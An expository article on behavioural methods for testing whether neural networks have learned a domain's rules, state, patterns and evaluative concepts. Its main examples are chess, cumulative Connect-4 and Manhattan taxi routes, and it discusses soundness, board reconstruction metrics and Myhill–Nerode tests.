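# Behavioural tests of the domain structure a neural network has learned

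## What domain structure is and how behaviour can reveal it

A neural network is a computer program whose outputs depend on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, an algorithm changes the parameters step by step until the outputs fit a collection of examples. Programmers don't write the rules of the subject into the network, so they can't say in advance which rules it will learn. A network trained on millions of chess games may produce good moves because its parameters capture how the pieces move and where they stand, because most positions resemble ones from its training games, or partly for both reasons.

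Domain structure is the set of rules, states, recurring patterns and evaluative concepts that organise a domain such as chess, city navigation or medicine. A behavioural test uses only a network's inputs and outputs, including its output probabilities, to measure how much of that structure the network has learned.

Philosophers also debate whether such systems understand anything. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, ties understanding to an internal model that tracks real patterns in its target. Following Daniel Dennett, Freeborn counts a pattern as real when some finite description of it compresses the data better than a plain list would and supports predictions that clearly beat chance. On this account, a system that has only memorised its examples has no understanding, and most systems fall between that and the ideal. Researchers can run behavioural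 tests without settling the philosophical question, but they do need an oracle, which is a program or procedure that supplies the correct answers for scoring the model.

Chess provides good oracles because its rules are exact. A tester can judge any move a model outputs, even one that nobody played in the original game.

### Four levels of structure

*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021) uses a position that shows how the two most basic levels differ. Each side has made three moves, and White's bishop is still on its starting square, f1. The *rules* of chess let a bishop slide diagonally but not jump, so this one can reach five squares: e2, d3, c4, b5 and a6. If a model moves it to g1, the move is one no bishop can make. If a model moves it to g2, the move follows a diagonal but lands on a square occupied by a white pawn. The oracle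 for rules is a program that lists the legal moves in any position, such as the open-source library python-chess.

The g2 mistake concerns the *state*, or everything about the past that affects what may happen next. In chess, this includes more than where the pieces are. A player may castle (move king and rook together in one turn) only if neither piece has moved before, so two boards that look the same can be different states. The oracle is a board simulator, which plays through the moves and outputs the result. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark of ten million games, scores networks on whether they reconstruct the board exactly from the move sequence. Some of its test games consist of random legal moves, where familiarity with human games helps little.

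*Patterns* are configurations that recur. After castling, a white king often stands on g1 with a rook on f1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. The rules allow these five pieces a vast number of other arrangements, but this one is very common in real games, and experienced players may store it as a single unit, or chunk. The oracle for patterns is a database of games, in which a tester can count how often a configuration occurs. The count depends on whose games the database holds, and it measures frequency rather than importance.

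*Evaluative concepts* concern what is good or bad in a position. King safety, the degree to which a king is exposed to attack, is one of them. No rule of chess mentions it, and a board simulator has no value for it. The usual oracle is an engine, a program that searches through possible continuations and scores the positions they lead to. Engines give the score in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, convert it into a winning chance with a standard formula:

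win % = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

An advantage of one pawn, or 100 centipawns, comes out at about 59 per cent.

An engine's score is an estimate, and its quality depends on the time available. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, hold that modern engines can serve as oracles when they search deeply enough. Ruoss and colleagues labelled their data with the engine Stockfish at 50 milliseconds per move, a setting at which it earned an Elo rating of 2713 against other programs. With 1.5 seconds per position it reached 2940. (Elo ratings measure playing strength from game results; a lead of 200 points corresponds to an expected score of about 76 per cent.) The engine also gives only one score for the whole position, so a tester interested in king safety has to compare positions that differ in little besides the king's exposure.

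*ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) sorts 3,500 chess questions into five categories that roughly follow the order in which people learn the game: rules and board state, recurring motifs, short tactics, judgement of positions, and verbal commentary. But a network may learn them in a different order, and some chess networks never encounter the earliest ones.

### Notation

Chess has several standard text formats, which differ in how much they leave a model to work out for itself. Universal Chess Interface (UCI) notation gives a move as its starting and destination squares, so g1f3 moves whatever piece is on g1 to f3. Standard algebraic notation, the form used in chess books, gives the same move as Nf3, where N identifies the piece as a knight. Portable Game Notation (PGN) records a whole game as a list of moves. Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN) describes a single position in one line: the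 placement of the pieces, the side to move, the castling rights, any square open to an en passant capture (a special pawn capture available for only one turn), and two move counters.

FEN records almost the full state of a chess game, but it omits earlier positions. These matter because a game can end in a draw when the same position occurs three times. Ruoss and colleagues had to add a separate check for repetitions because their network's only input was FEN.

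### Three kinds of model

A *sequence model* learns from move lists alone. Toshniwal and colleagues split each game into tokens, the units the model reads and predicts. Their vocabulary of 77 tokens consists of the 64 squares, ten symbols for pieces and three special markers. Given the tokens e2, e4, e7, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. If the game continued with e5, the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make e5 more probable after that history, and repeats this across all the games. Training minimises the sum of −log *M*(*a*ₜ | *a*₁…*a*ₜ₋₁), where *M* is the probability the model gives to token *a*ₜ after the tokens before it.

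This procedure includes no description of a board, but Toshniwal and colleagues point out that to produce a legal move the model must infer whose turn it is, represent where all the pieces are, select one that can move, and move it legally. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) took a similar approach, training a model on the individual characters of PGN records of 16 million games from the website Lichess. It produced legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time.

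A *board-reading network* receives the position directly. Ruoss and colleagues' network takes a FEN line and a candidate move and estimates the chance of winning after that move. Ordinary code outside the network lists the legal moves, and the system plays the one with the highest estimate. The network in the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero takes the 64 squares as input, and Bhaskar and colleagues describe its output as probabilities over legal moves and the chances of a win, draw or loss. Neither system can play an illegal move or has to reconstruct the board from the move history. Their games therefore don't show whether the networks have learned the rules, though testers can still examine them for patterns and evaluative concepts.

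*General language models*, such as those behind chat assistants, learn from all kinds of text, only a little of it about chess. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had models current in February 2026 play each other at chess. On each turn, a model received the FEN line and the PGN history, but no list of legal moves. It could retry an invalid answer up to three times, and a fourth failure lost the game. Google's two Gemini 3 models needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game on average, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five and often more than ten. The retry count is a rough measure of rule knowledge, since it includes moves in the wrong format. It doesn't measure state tracking, because the prompt supplied the current position every time.

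### Valid continuations, soundness and completeness

A valid continuation is a next move, or a sequence of moves, that the rules allow. A model is sound if it never produces an invalid continuation after a valid history, and complete if it can produce every valid continuation. A program that always plays the alphabetically first legal move is sound but far from complete, while one that assigns equal probability to every conceivable move is complete but often produces illegal moves.

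Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, make the idea of soundness precise. Let *s* be a history of moves and *W*(*s*) the set of valid next moves after it. A history is valid if each of its moves belonged to the valid set at the time. The model assigns a probability *M*(*a* | *s*) to each possible move *a*, and a decoding rule *m* turns those probabilities into one chosen move, *m*(*s*). The most common rule, greedy decoding, picks the most probable move. Then:

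The model with decoding rule *m* is **sound** if *m*(*s*) ∈ *W*(*s*) for every valid history *s* with *W*(*s*) ≠ ∅.

The last condition excludes finished games, because no legal move exists after checkmate. Soundness depends on both the model and the decoding rule. A network whose most probable move is always legal can still produce illegal moves if the decoding rule samples moves from its probabilities.

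Completeness depends on the whole set of moves *G*(*s*) that a model might produce after a history *s*. The model is **complete** if *W*(*s*) ⊆ *G*(*s*) for every valid history. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) say that a model "recovers" its domain when it can generate a sequence if and only if that sequence is valid, so the two sets must be equal. In practice, a network gives every move some probability, so a tester must choose a threshold ε and count only moves with a probability above it. The verdict can then depend on ε, whereas testing soundness under greedy decoding doesn't require a threshold.

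There is also a theoretical reason to ask for soundness first. Balogh and Jelasity cite a 1967 result by E. Mark Gold that no learner can reliably become both sound and complete from valid examples alone, even in simple formal languages. Examples of the moves people played don't show whether an unseen move is forbidden or merely unplayed. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan showed in 2024 that soundness alone is achievable in principle. Legal and illegal moves are even harder to tell apart when the examples are good chess games, because a terrible legal move is then about as rare as an illegal one. A low probability for such a move may reflect imitation of strong players rather than ignorance of the rules.

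One invalid move after a valid history shows that a model is not sound, but no number of correct moves proves that it is. Even at Karvonen's legal-move rate of 99.8 per cent, about one game in thirteen would contain an illegal move within the model's first 40 if errors were independent. Balogh and Jelasity trained models that made legal moves 99.75 to 99.98 per cent of the time in ordinary test games, and found that none of them was sound.

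### Why playing strength does not settle the question

A program that plays random legal moves follows the rules perfectly but loses to almost everyone. A network can also play well without having learned the rules, as the board-reading networks can, because something outside them ensures that their moves are legal.

Bhaskar and colleagues estimate ratings of 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 2730 for the median grandmaster in fast games on Lichess. These ratings predict results, but they cannot be used to tell whether a model misreads the board or reads it correctly and judges the position badly.

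Ratings also depend on the opponents. The largest network of Ruoss and colleagues reached 2895 against humans on Lichess but only 2299 against other programs. The researchers suggest several possible reasons: people resign lost positions while programs play on, the two groups of players rarely meet, and programs may punish tactical mistakes more severely. They also found that when the network was winning easily, it sometimes switched between plans until it lost the win. Its training data gave every forced checkmate the same value of 100 per cent, however many moves it took, so the network had no reason to prefer the quicker one. Rating scales differ as well. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues set their weakest model to zero, so a rating of 1325 in their table is not equivalent to 1325 on Lichess.

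Karvonen's model shows how much playing strength can depend on familiar positions. It won 69.6 per cent of its games against the weakest setting of Stockfish from the normal starting position, but 16.7 per cent when each game began with 20 random moves. A model that imitates human games may continue badly after a bad start, because the people who play such openings are usually weak, so this drop does not show that the model had merely memorised normal chess. When Karvonen altered the network's internal values in a direction associated with skilled players, the win rate on the random boards rose to 43.2 per cent. The model therefore already had some ability that the lower win rate did not reveal.

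Even a model that nearly always makes correct next moves may not have learned the domain's structure. Vafa and colleagues trained models on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models' turns were valid nearly 100 per cent of the time, but the street map implied by their outputs looked little like the real one, and their route planning broke down when the researchers introduced detours.

### Behaviour and internal inspection

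The main alternative to behavioural testing is to look inside the network, often with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property such as the board position from internal activations. This requires access that companies rarely give outsiders. A probe may also read information that the network doesn't use to choose its moves. Balogh and Jelasity found little causal connection between that information and the choice of move in most of their models. A behavioural test measures what the network uses, at least on the items tested. Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) add in *Tracking World States with Language Models* that the same test can compare networks of quite different design.

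Behavioural tests do not show the mechanism behind a network's answers. Two networks may give identical answers on every test item even if one updates something like a board after each move and the other combines hundreds of narrow rules of thumb. A test can distinguish them only if it happens to include a case where the rules of thumb fail.

Harang and colleagues note that their method needs rules that a computer can execute, which many domains lack, and that a language model's answers can change with the wording of the prompt. A model may also track a position correctly but make a mistake in writing it down, so a right answer is stronger evidence that the model has learned the structure than a wrong answer is that it hasn't.

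## Asking a model for the current state

The most direct test of state tracking is to give a model a history of moves and ask a question that can't be answered without knowing the resulting position. A tester can ask for something as small as where one knight can legally move, which even a model that only predicts moves can answer, or for the whole board, which requires a model that can write one out.

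### Completing a move

In 2021 Toshniwal and colleagues devised short prompts to test whether chess models trained only on move lists track the board state. A UCI move consists of a starting square followed by a destination square, so a tester can supply the first and let the model predict the second, without a linear probe.

Suppose a model is given the history e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6, followed by the token f3. The prompt doesn't name the piece on f3, so the model has to infer that it is a knight from the fact that White moved it there from g1, where a knight starts. From f3 a knight can reach at most eight squares: d2, d4, e1, e5, g1, g5, h2 and h4. White's own pieces occupy d4, e1 and h2, which leaves d2, e5, g1, g5 and h4. Before White's latest move, which took the pawn from d2 to d4, the knight could have gone to d4 but not to d2. A model that had failed to register that move could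 be expected to answer d4.

A tester can require the answer to match the move played (exact-move scoring) or accept any legal move (legal-move scoring). In the game that supplied this history, White next played the bishop from f1 to b5. If the prompt ends in f1, exact-move scoring accepts only b5, while legal-move scoring accepts any of the bishop's five destinations. A model that answers c4, a sensible move, is therefore marked correct only under legal-move scoring. Exact-move scoring mixes knowledge of the position with the ability to guess what a particular player chose. Toshniwal and colleagues' model trained on 200,000 games gave a legal destination for 97.7 per cent of the prompts but matched the move played for only 52.0 per cent. Picking a legal destination at random would match the move played 19.6 per cent of the time.

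When the prompt named a movable piece other than the one that moved next, the share of legal answers fell to 91.9 per cent. Such a piece may have no good moves, so part of the drop may come from the model imitating good play.

To test where a model places a piece without asking where the piece should go, the researchers trained a second version. They inserted a letter for the piece type before a random 15 per cent of the moves in its training games. After the history above, a tester can then add N for knight, and the correct answers are f3 and b1. This version gave a correct square every time for the type of piece that moved next, and 99.6 per cent of the time for other types. It gave a legal destination for 97.0 per cent of prompts, so most of its errors were about where pieces could go rather than where they were.

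A single legal answer is also little evidence that the model knows the other legal moves. Toshniwal and colleagues therefore checked as many of the model's top predictions as there were legal destinations, so the top five if there were five. On average, 85.6 per cent of these were legal. This is a weak form of the completeness test, and the model's imitation of real players probably lowers this score too.

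### Four ways to score the same mistake

Asking for the whole board usually means asking for a FEN line. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) has a short example. The moves e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 lead to

rnbqkbnr/pppp1ppp/8/4p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R b KQkq - 1 2

The notation lists the board from the top rank down, with capitals for White's pieces and digits for runs of empty squares. The remaining fields begin with b, for Black to move, and end with the two move counters.

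*Exact reconstruction* gives a point only if the model reports the entire state correctly. A model is unlikely to do this by luck in an unfamiliar position, but an answer with only the move counter wrong scores the same as a nonsensical board.

*Per-square accuracy* gives partial credit by counting how many of the 64 squares the model gets right. It tends to overstate how well a model tracks the board, because most squares don't change in a few moves. After the six moves in the knight example, only 12 squares differ from the starting position. A program that always output the starting position would score 52 out of 64, or 81 per cent.

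*Legal-move overlap*, which Harang and colleagues proposed in 2025, compares what a player could do on the two boards. Let *S* be the true state, *S′* the state the model reports, and *A*(*S*) the set of all valid sequences of *m* moves from *S*. Then:

precision = |*A*(*S*) ∩ *A*(*S′*)| / |*A*(*S′*)|

recall = |*A*(*S*) ∩ *A*(*S′*)| / |*A*(*S*)|

Precision falls when the reported board allows moves that are really illegal, and recall falls when it rules out moves that are really legal.

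*Legal completion*, the score from the previous section's prompts, is the easiest of the four to compute and covers the least of the board. The table gives all four scores for two mistakes in the position from the knight example, where White has 36 legal moves. In one, the model's output places Black's h6 pawn on h7, where it stood before the last move. In the other, the output places White's f1 bishop on e2.

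| Score | Pawn reported on h7 | Bishop reported on e2 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal destinations from f3 | all five correct | all five correct |
| Exact reconstruction | wrong | wrong |
| Per-square accuracy | 62 of 64 (97%) | 62 of 64 (97%) |
| Precision, one move ahead | 36 of 36 (100%) | 29 of 37 (78%) |
| Recall, one move ahead | 36 of 36 (100%) | 29 of 36 (81%) |

The misplaced bishop changes White's legal moves, for instance by allowing castling, which is illegal on the true board. The misplaced pawn changes none of White's moves in UCI notation, because the bishop on c1 can go to h6 whether or not it captures something there. It does change Black's replies, because the rook on h8 can move to h7 on the true board but not on the reported one.

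Larger mistakes can widen the gap between per-square accuracy and legal-move overlap. Harang and colleagues point out that a board with a missing king has a per-square accuracy above 98 per cent, although no game of chess could continue from it. If the model gets every square right but gives the wrong side to move, per-square accuracy is 100 per cent and the overlap is zero.

Looking further ahead catches mistakes like the pawn's but takes more computation. If a fraction *p* of moves agree at each step, the overlap after *m* moves is *p*ᵐ, and a tester who samples whole sequences at random needs exponentially more of them as *m* grows. Harang and colleagues instead estimated the agreement at each step and multiplied the results, so the required sample grows roughly with the square of *m*.

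The researchers tried the score on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, with 10,000 Lichess games cut off at lengths from 5 to 50 moves. The model read the PGN record and had to write the FEN line. Average precision four moves ahead was about 0.6 for the shortest games and 0.015 for the longest. If agreement were equal at every step, this would mean that 88 and 35 per cent of moves agreed at each step. The researchers also compared precision with edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one FEN line into the other. The two scores ranked the answers similarly overall (Kendall's tau was 0.69, where 1 means identical rankings), but less so as games got longer. Edit distance is thus a fair substitute for precision when a model's boards are nearly right, but not when they are badly wrong.

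### Reconstructing the board after every move

Benjamin Walker and Terry Lyons built *Chess-World-Model* to compare network designs on exact reconstruction. The training games come from Lichess and include the correct state after every move. The benchmark therefore measures how well a design can learn to update a state when it is trained on the correct answers. It doesn't show whether a model would learn the same thing from predicting moves.

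Each move enters the network as one token. The network then outputs 75 labels, one for each square and 11 for the side to move, castling rights, en passant square and two move counters. The main score is the share of states with all 75 labels correct. Walker and Lyons compared a Transformer, the design behind most language models, with three recurrent networks, SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet. The Transformer has access to every earlier move for each output, while the recurrent networks compress the history into an internal summary that they update after each move. Walker and Lyons tested each network at roughly 3, 8, 18 and 40 million parameters.

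The original benchmark had two tests of 10,000 games each. One used real games from a later month than the training data. The other used games in which a program chose uniformly at random among the legal moves at every turn. The random games contain no unfamiliar tokens, since the same 1,968 moves occur in the training data. But they average about 328 moves (counting each side's moves separately), compared with 69 in the real games. A revised version of the benchmark therefore adds a third test, with the random games cut to the lengths of the real ones.

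On the real games, accuracy differed widely among the smaller networks. At about 8 million parameters, the Transformer got 74.4 per cent of states exactly right and Gated DeltaNet 99.1 per cent. At 18 million, every design scored above 99.8 per cent. The table gives the percentages for the largest size, and its last column covers only the 64 squares.

| Network | Real games | Random, cut to human lengths | Random, full length | Random, full length, squares only |
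|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 99.96 | 97.38 | 72.93 | 81.25 |
| SLiCE | 99.95 | 96.60 | 73.46 | 84.97 |
| Mamba-3 | 99.99 | 99.03 | 81.13 | 92.08 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.96 | 98.71 | 61.19 | 87.44 |

On real games, the large networks make so few mistakes that the confidence intervals overlap, but on the shortened random games the intervals don't overlap at any size. A network can do well on human games partly by learning which positions people usually reach, and that helps much less when the moves are random. Boards repeated from training account for little of the high scores. When Walker and Lyons left those boards out, all four large networks still got over 99.9 per cent of states right.

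The shortened games also show that unfamiliar moves and long games cause separate problems. Random moves alone cut the 8-million-parameter Transformer's score from 74.4 to 39.1 per cent. They lowered the largest Transformer's score by less than 3 points, and the full-length games lowered it by another 24. Length may not account for all of that 24-point drop, since positions late in a random game are probably also the least like those in human games.

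Gated DeltaNet has the lowest score on full-length random games, but it ranks second when only the squares are scored. It got both move counters right in 65.9 per cent of states. The counters rarely affect which moves are legal, so these mistakes would barely change a legal-move overlap score, but under exact reconstruction a wrong counter fails the whole state, just as a missing queen does. Between moves 500 and 520, none of the four networks got any complete state right, although 93 to 97 per cent of their individual labels were correct. For a fair comparison, a benchmark should score the pieces, the rules-related labels and the counters separately as well as together.

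Testing on random games can also reveal a weaker design that is hard to detect on real games. The largest version of Mamba-2, the predecessor of Mamba-3, scored 99.88 per cent on real games, barely below its successor. On full-length random games it scored 50.0 per cent, 31 points below Mamba-3. However, Walker and Lyons report only one final training run per network, so the benchmark's confidence intervals reflect the choice of test games but not the random variation between training runs. Small differences between designs might change if they retrained the networks.

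### Blindfold chess for general language models

General language models have had no such training, and they have scored much lower on whole boards. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *ChessArena*, tested two models in a "blindfold" mode, in which a model receives the game only as a conversation, one move per message. When asked to reconstruct the board in 100 positions, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 5 per cent of cases and Doubao-Seed-1-6-Thinking in 1 per cent. With so few positions, this difference is only weak evidence that one model is better at the task than the other.

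The same two models did very well when they were given the position. Given a FEN line and the name of a square, both identified the piece on that square every time, and over 99 per cent of the moves they listed for the piece were legal. Their difficulty in blindfold mode therefore did not come from failing to learn how the pieces move.

Some of the errors had causes other than failing to track the state. Liu and colleagues found that many answers had the wrong move number at the end of the FEN line, and that models often fell into repetition. In one example, Doubao-Seed-1-6-Thinking started listing a white knight's moves, then repeated the same two moves over and over. An answer like that scores zero under exact reconstruction, whatever the model had worked out before the loop began. Per-square accuracy or legal-move overlap would have shown how close the completed answers were to the correct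 position.

Legal-move rates are much higher than reconstruction rates. In a larger set of 1,000 blindfold positions, without a list of legal moves, DeepSeek-R1 chose a legal move 44.6 per cent of the time. GPT-4.1, which does not produce a long chain of reasoning before it answers, did so 72.7 per cent of the time, slightly more than the 71.6 per cent when it was given the board. Liu and colleagues observed that GPT-4.1 often continued with the piece that had moved last. If a piece has just moved to h3, a move from h3 has a fair chance of being legal, and the model can produce one without tracking much of the rest of the board.

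DeepSeek-R1's legal answers came after 72 conversation turns on average and its illegal ones after 112. For GPT-4.1, the average was 94 for both. This fits the view that DeepSeek-R1 was rebuilding the board, which gets harder with every move, while GPT-4.1 relied mostly on recent messages.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. OpenAI's o3 was already much better than the others, making legal moves 86.9 per cent of the time in blindfold mode, but Liu and colleagues did not include it in the reconstruction test. The scores of 5 and 1 per cent are therefore not a reliable guide to the abilities of models released in 2026.

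### Notation, prompt format and permitted reasoning

The input format determines how much tracking a test requires. A FEN line gives the position, whereas a model has to replay a PGN record to recover it, as *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) points out. In the state-tracking questions of Wen and colleagues' *ChessQA*, the model receives a FEN line and 1 to 15 further moves and has to give the resulting FEN line, so it has to update a board but not build one from a long history. Toshniwal and colleagues instead used histories of 51 to 100 moves from the start of the game.

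Move notations also differ in the information they include. In the knight example, the knights on b1 and f3 can both go to d2. These moves are Nbd2 and Nfd2 in standard notation, and b1d2 and f3d2 in UCI. If only one knight could reach d2, the move would be just Nd2 in standard notation, and the model would have to work out which knight had moved. Standard notation also marks captures and checks, which UCI leaves out. Wen and colleagues chose UCI for their answers because a move's spelling doesn't depend on the rest of the board, which makes exact scoring simple.

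Extra information in the training data can have an even larger effect. When Toshniwal and colleagues trained a model on only 15,000 games, adding piece letters to some of the moves raised the share of legal destinations from 74.0 to 88.4 per cent, although the test prompts contained no such letters. With 200,000 games, the advantage disappeared.

For general language models, the familiarity of the format also seems to matter. GPT-4.1 chose legal moves 68.4 per cent of the time from a board alone, 70.2 per cent when Liu and colleagues added earlier moves in UCI, and 75.4 per cent when they added them in PGN. They suggest that PGN is closer to the model's training text. *LLM CHESS* (2025) found that the effect of format varies by model. OpenAI's o4-mini got results 15 per cent better with a board drawn in plain letters than with one drawn in chess symbols, and a further 6.7 per cent better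 with FEN, while xAI's Grok 3 Mini performed about equally well with all three. These results come from whole games, so they don't show how accurately either model read the board.

Testers must also decide whether a model may reason in writing before it answers. If it may, it can write down the board after each move and refer back to these notes. The test then measures whether the model can carry out that procedure, which may be what a tester of a chat assistant wants to know. If the model must instead answer in the next token, as with Toshniwal and colleagues' prompts, the test measures what the network can work out without notes.

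Written reasoning does not always help. Liu and colleagues showed models the board without a list of legal moves. When they allowed reasoning instead of banning it, GPT-4.1's rate of legal moves fell from 74.0 to 71.6 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 75.2 to 68.4 per cent, while DeepSeek-V3.1's rose from 56.3 to 63.7 per cent. A limit on answer length can also affect the score. Liu and colleagues allowed models with long reasoning up to 16,384 tokens, so a model that rewrites the board after each of 100 moves has about 160 tokens per move.

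## Testing whether equivalent histories get the same continuations

A tester can check whether a model tracks the state of a game without asking it to describe the board. The chess openings 1.e4 e6 2.d4 d5 and 1.d4 e6 2.e4 d5 lead to the same position, so the two games can continue in the same ways. A model that tracks the position should allow the same continuations after either history. In 2024 Vafa and colleagues turned this idea into a compression test. They paired it with a distinction test, which measures whether a model allows different continuations after histories that lead to different states.

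The tester first has to decide which histories count as equivalent. In the example above, even the move counters in the two FEN lines agree. After 1.Nf3 Nf6 2.Ng1 Ng8, however, the pieces are back where they started but the counters have advanced. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) identifies a chess position by its pieces, side to move, castling rights and en passant rights, ignoring the counters. That is enough if the tester only wants to know which moves are legal. If the tester's rules end a game automatically after 75 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move, the state must also include the counter that tracks such moves, because it affects what may happen next.

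FEN can also separate histories that should count as equivalent. The moves 1.e4 d5 2.d4 e6 give the same board again, but Black's last move advanced a pawn one square instead of two. A program that follows the FEN standard literally records d6 as an en passant square after the first two histories and no square after this one, although no white pawn could capture on d6 in any of the three.

### States and the continuations that separate them

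Vafa and colleagues describe a domain as a deterministic finite automaton, which has a finite set of states, a starting state, a finite set of tokens (such as moves or turns), and a rule δ(*q*, *a*) that gives the next state when token *a* occurs in state *q*. Invalid tokens lead to a reject state, which the automaton cannot leave. A sequence is valid if it never enters that state.

Two histories are equivalent if exactly the same continuations are valid after both. According to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, published in the late 1950s, a finite automaton can describe a domain if and only if grouping equivalent histories together gives a finite number of groups. The smallest such automaton has one state for each group. For any two of its states, at least one continuation is therefore valid from one but not the other, though that continuation may be long.

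For example, the chess history 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 leaves the pieces on the same squares as the same history followed by 3.Rg1 Rb8 4.Rh1 Ra8. White also has the same legal moves, because the bishop on f1 prevents castling in both cases. But after the second history White has lost the right to castle kingside, because the rook has moved. The continuation f1c4 g8f6 e1g1, in which White develops the bishop and then castles, is therefore valid only after the first history. No continuation of one or two moves distinguishes the two states.

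Let *L*(*q*) be the set of continuations valid from state *q*. The *Myhill–Nerode interior* of two states is the set of continuations valid from both, *L*(*q*₁) ∩ *L*(*q*₂). The *Myhill–Nerode boundary*, *B*(*q*₁, *q*₂), is the set of continuations that are valid from *q*₁ but become invalid from *q*₂ only at their last token. In the castling example, f1c4 g8f6 is in the interior and f1c4 g8f6 e1g1 is in the boundary. If the states are swapped, the boundary is empty, because losing the right to castle never makes a new move legal.

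A model has a boundary too. It *accepts* a continuation after a history *s* if it gives every token in it a probability above a threshold ε. Let *L*ₘ(*s*) be the set of continuations it accepts, and let *B*ₘ(*s*₁, *s*₂) be the boundary between two histories according to those sets. Then:

boundary recall = |*B*(*q*₁, *q*₂) ∩ (*L*ₘ(*s*₁) \ *L*ₘ(*s*₂))| / |*B*(*q*₁, *q*₂)|

boundary precision = |*B*ₘ(*s*₁, *s*₂) ∩ (*L*(*q*₁) \ *L*(*q*₂))| / |*B*ₘ(*s*₁, *s*₂)|

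The backslash means "but not in". Recall is the share of real differences between the states that the model reproduces. A model that missed the rook's moves and accepted castling after both histories would have lower recall. Precision is the share of the differences the model produces that are real.

The distinction test uses pairs of different states and reports both precision and recall. In the compression test, the two histories lead to the same state, so there are no real differences in which continuations are valid, and recall is undefined. Precision is 1 if the model accepts the same continuations after both histories and 0 if it doesn't.

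### Cumulative Connect-4

Vafa and colleagues prove that if a model accepts exactly the valid next tokens after every valid history, it also accepts exactly the valid continuations. A perfect next-token score would therefore show that equivalent histories get the same continuations. They use a simple game, cumulative Connect-4, to show that a nearly perfect score is much weaker evidence of this.

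Two players take turns dropping disks into a grid with seven columns until the grid is full, even if someone gets four in a row. A move is valid if its column still has room, so the state is the number of disks in each column. With 1,000 rows, each column can hold from 0 to 1,000 disks, and the share of states with no full column is (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3 per cent. A program that picks a column uniformly at random, keeping no record of the game, always makes a valid move in those states.

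Suppose two states differ only in the first column, which has room for three more disks in one state and two in the other. The continuations 1, 1, 1 and 1, 4, 1, 1 are both in the boundary. The random program gives every column a probability of 1/7 after every history, so it accepts these continuations in both states. Its boundary recall is 0 for this and every other pair of different states.

The same program gets a perfect score on the compression test, since it never treats two histories differently. A high compression score is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the domain's structure unless its distinction score is also high.

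Testing slightly longer continuations may not be enough either. Vafa and colleagues give an example of two boards that have the same valid next moves and can only be separated by continuations of at least four moves. Some continuations don't separate them until the 30th move.

### Running the tests

A tester can't check every continuation, because their number grows exponentially with length. Vafa and colleagues therefore sample them. Their compression test on taxi routes works as follows:

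1. Choose a state at random, which here means a current intersection and a destination.
2. Choose a length at random, and walk backwards from the intersection for that many steps, twice. This gives two different routes of equal length to the same place.
3. Set the threshold ε. The main experiments use 0.01.
4. Sample 30 complete continuations from the model after the first route, using only tokens with a probability above ε.
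5. Calculate the probability of each of those tokens after the second route. If even one is not above ε, the pair scores 0. Otherwise it scores 1.

The final score is an average over many states. It is an upper bound, because sampling more continuations can only reveal more disagreements. One model's score fell from 0.14 with 10 continuations to 0.10 with 30.

For the distinction test, the researchers sampled two different states and a route to each. They found the true boundary by listing all continuations of up to five turns and estimated the model's boundary from 30 samples.

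Working backwards from a position to the histories that lead to it is harder in a board game. For Othello, Vafa and colleagues simulated 1,000 random games and picked boards that occurred in at least two games. Random chess games seldom reach the same position after the first few moves, so a chess tester would do better to reorder independent moves, as in the opening example.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

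The taxi study used trips from early 2014 and a street network with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets between them. Each training sequence consisted of an origin, a destination, a list of compass directions and an end token. Each state combines an intersection with a destination, so the automaton has about 21 million states.

The researchers built three training sets. The first contained 2.9 million *shortest paths*. The second contained 31 million *noisy shortest paths*, calculated after adding random delays to the streets to imitate traffic. The third contained 91 million *random walks* through the network, with the end of each walk used as its destination. They trained Transformers from scratch on each set and tested the best one.

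All three models gave valid routes for 96 to 99 per cent of new pairs of origin and destination. The shortest-paths model found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time. The next table gives the test scores. Its first column shows how often the most probable next turn was valid.

| Training set | Valid next turn | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
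| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The next-turn values of 1.00 are rounded, and no model was perfect. The random-walks model almost always distinguished different states, but for half the states it accepted a continuation after one route and rejected it after another route to the same place. Its compression score was 100 per cent when Vafa and colleagues limited continuations to a single turn.

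The scores of the first two models are harder to interpret. Both models were tested on random walks, which are similar to the third training set but very different from shortest paths. In addition, a model that predicted shortest paths perfectly would give almost no probability to legal turns that lead away from the destination, so it would get a low distinction recall even if it had learned the whole map.

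Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, offer an explanation for the gap between single turns and whole routes, based on the internal activations of the random-walks model. Manhattan's intersections fall into only 104 groups when sorted by the turns they allow, and the model represented intersections from the same group in similar ways. When it confused two intersections in the same group, its next turn was therefore usually still legal. A model that tracked only the taxi's current group, and not its location, could score perfectly on the next turn. Vafa and colleagues had reported a similar grouping in 2025, using a later test that involves fine-tuning.

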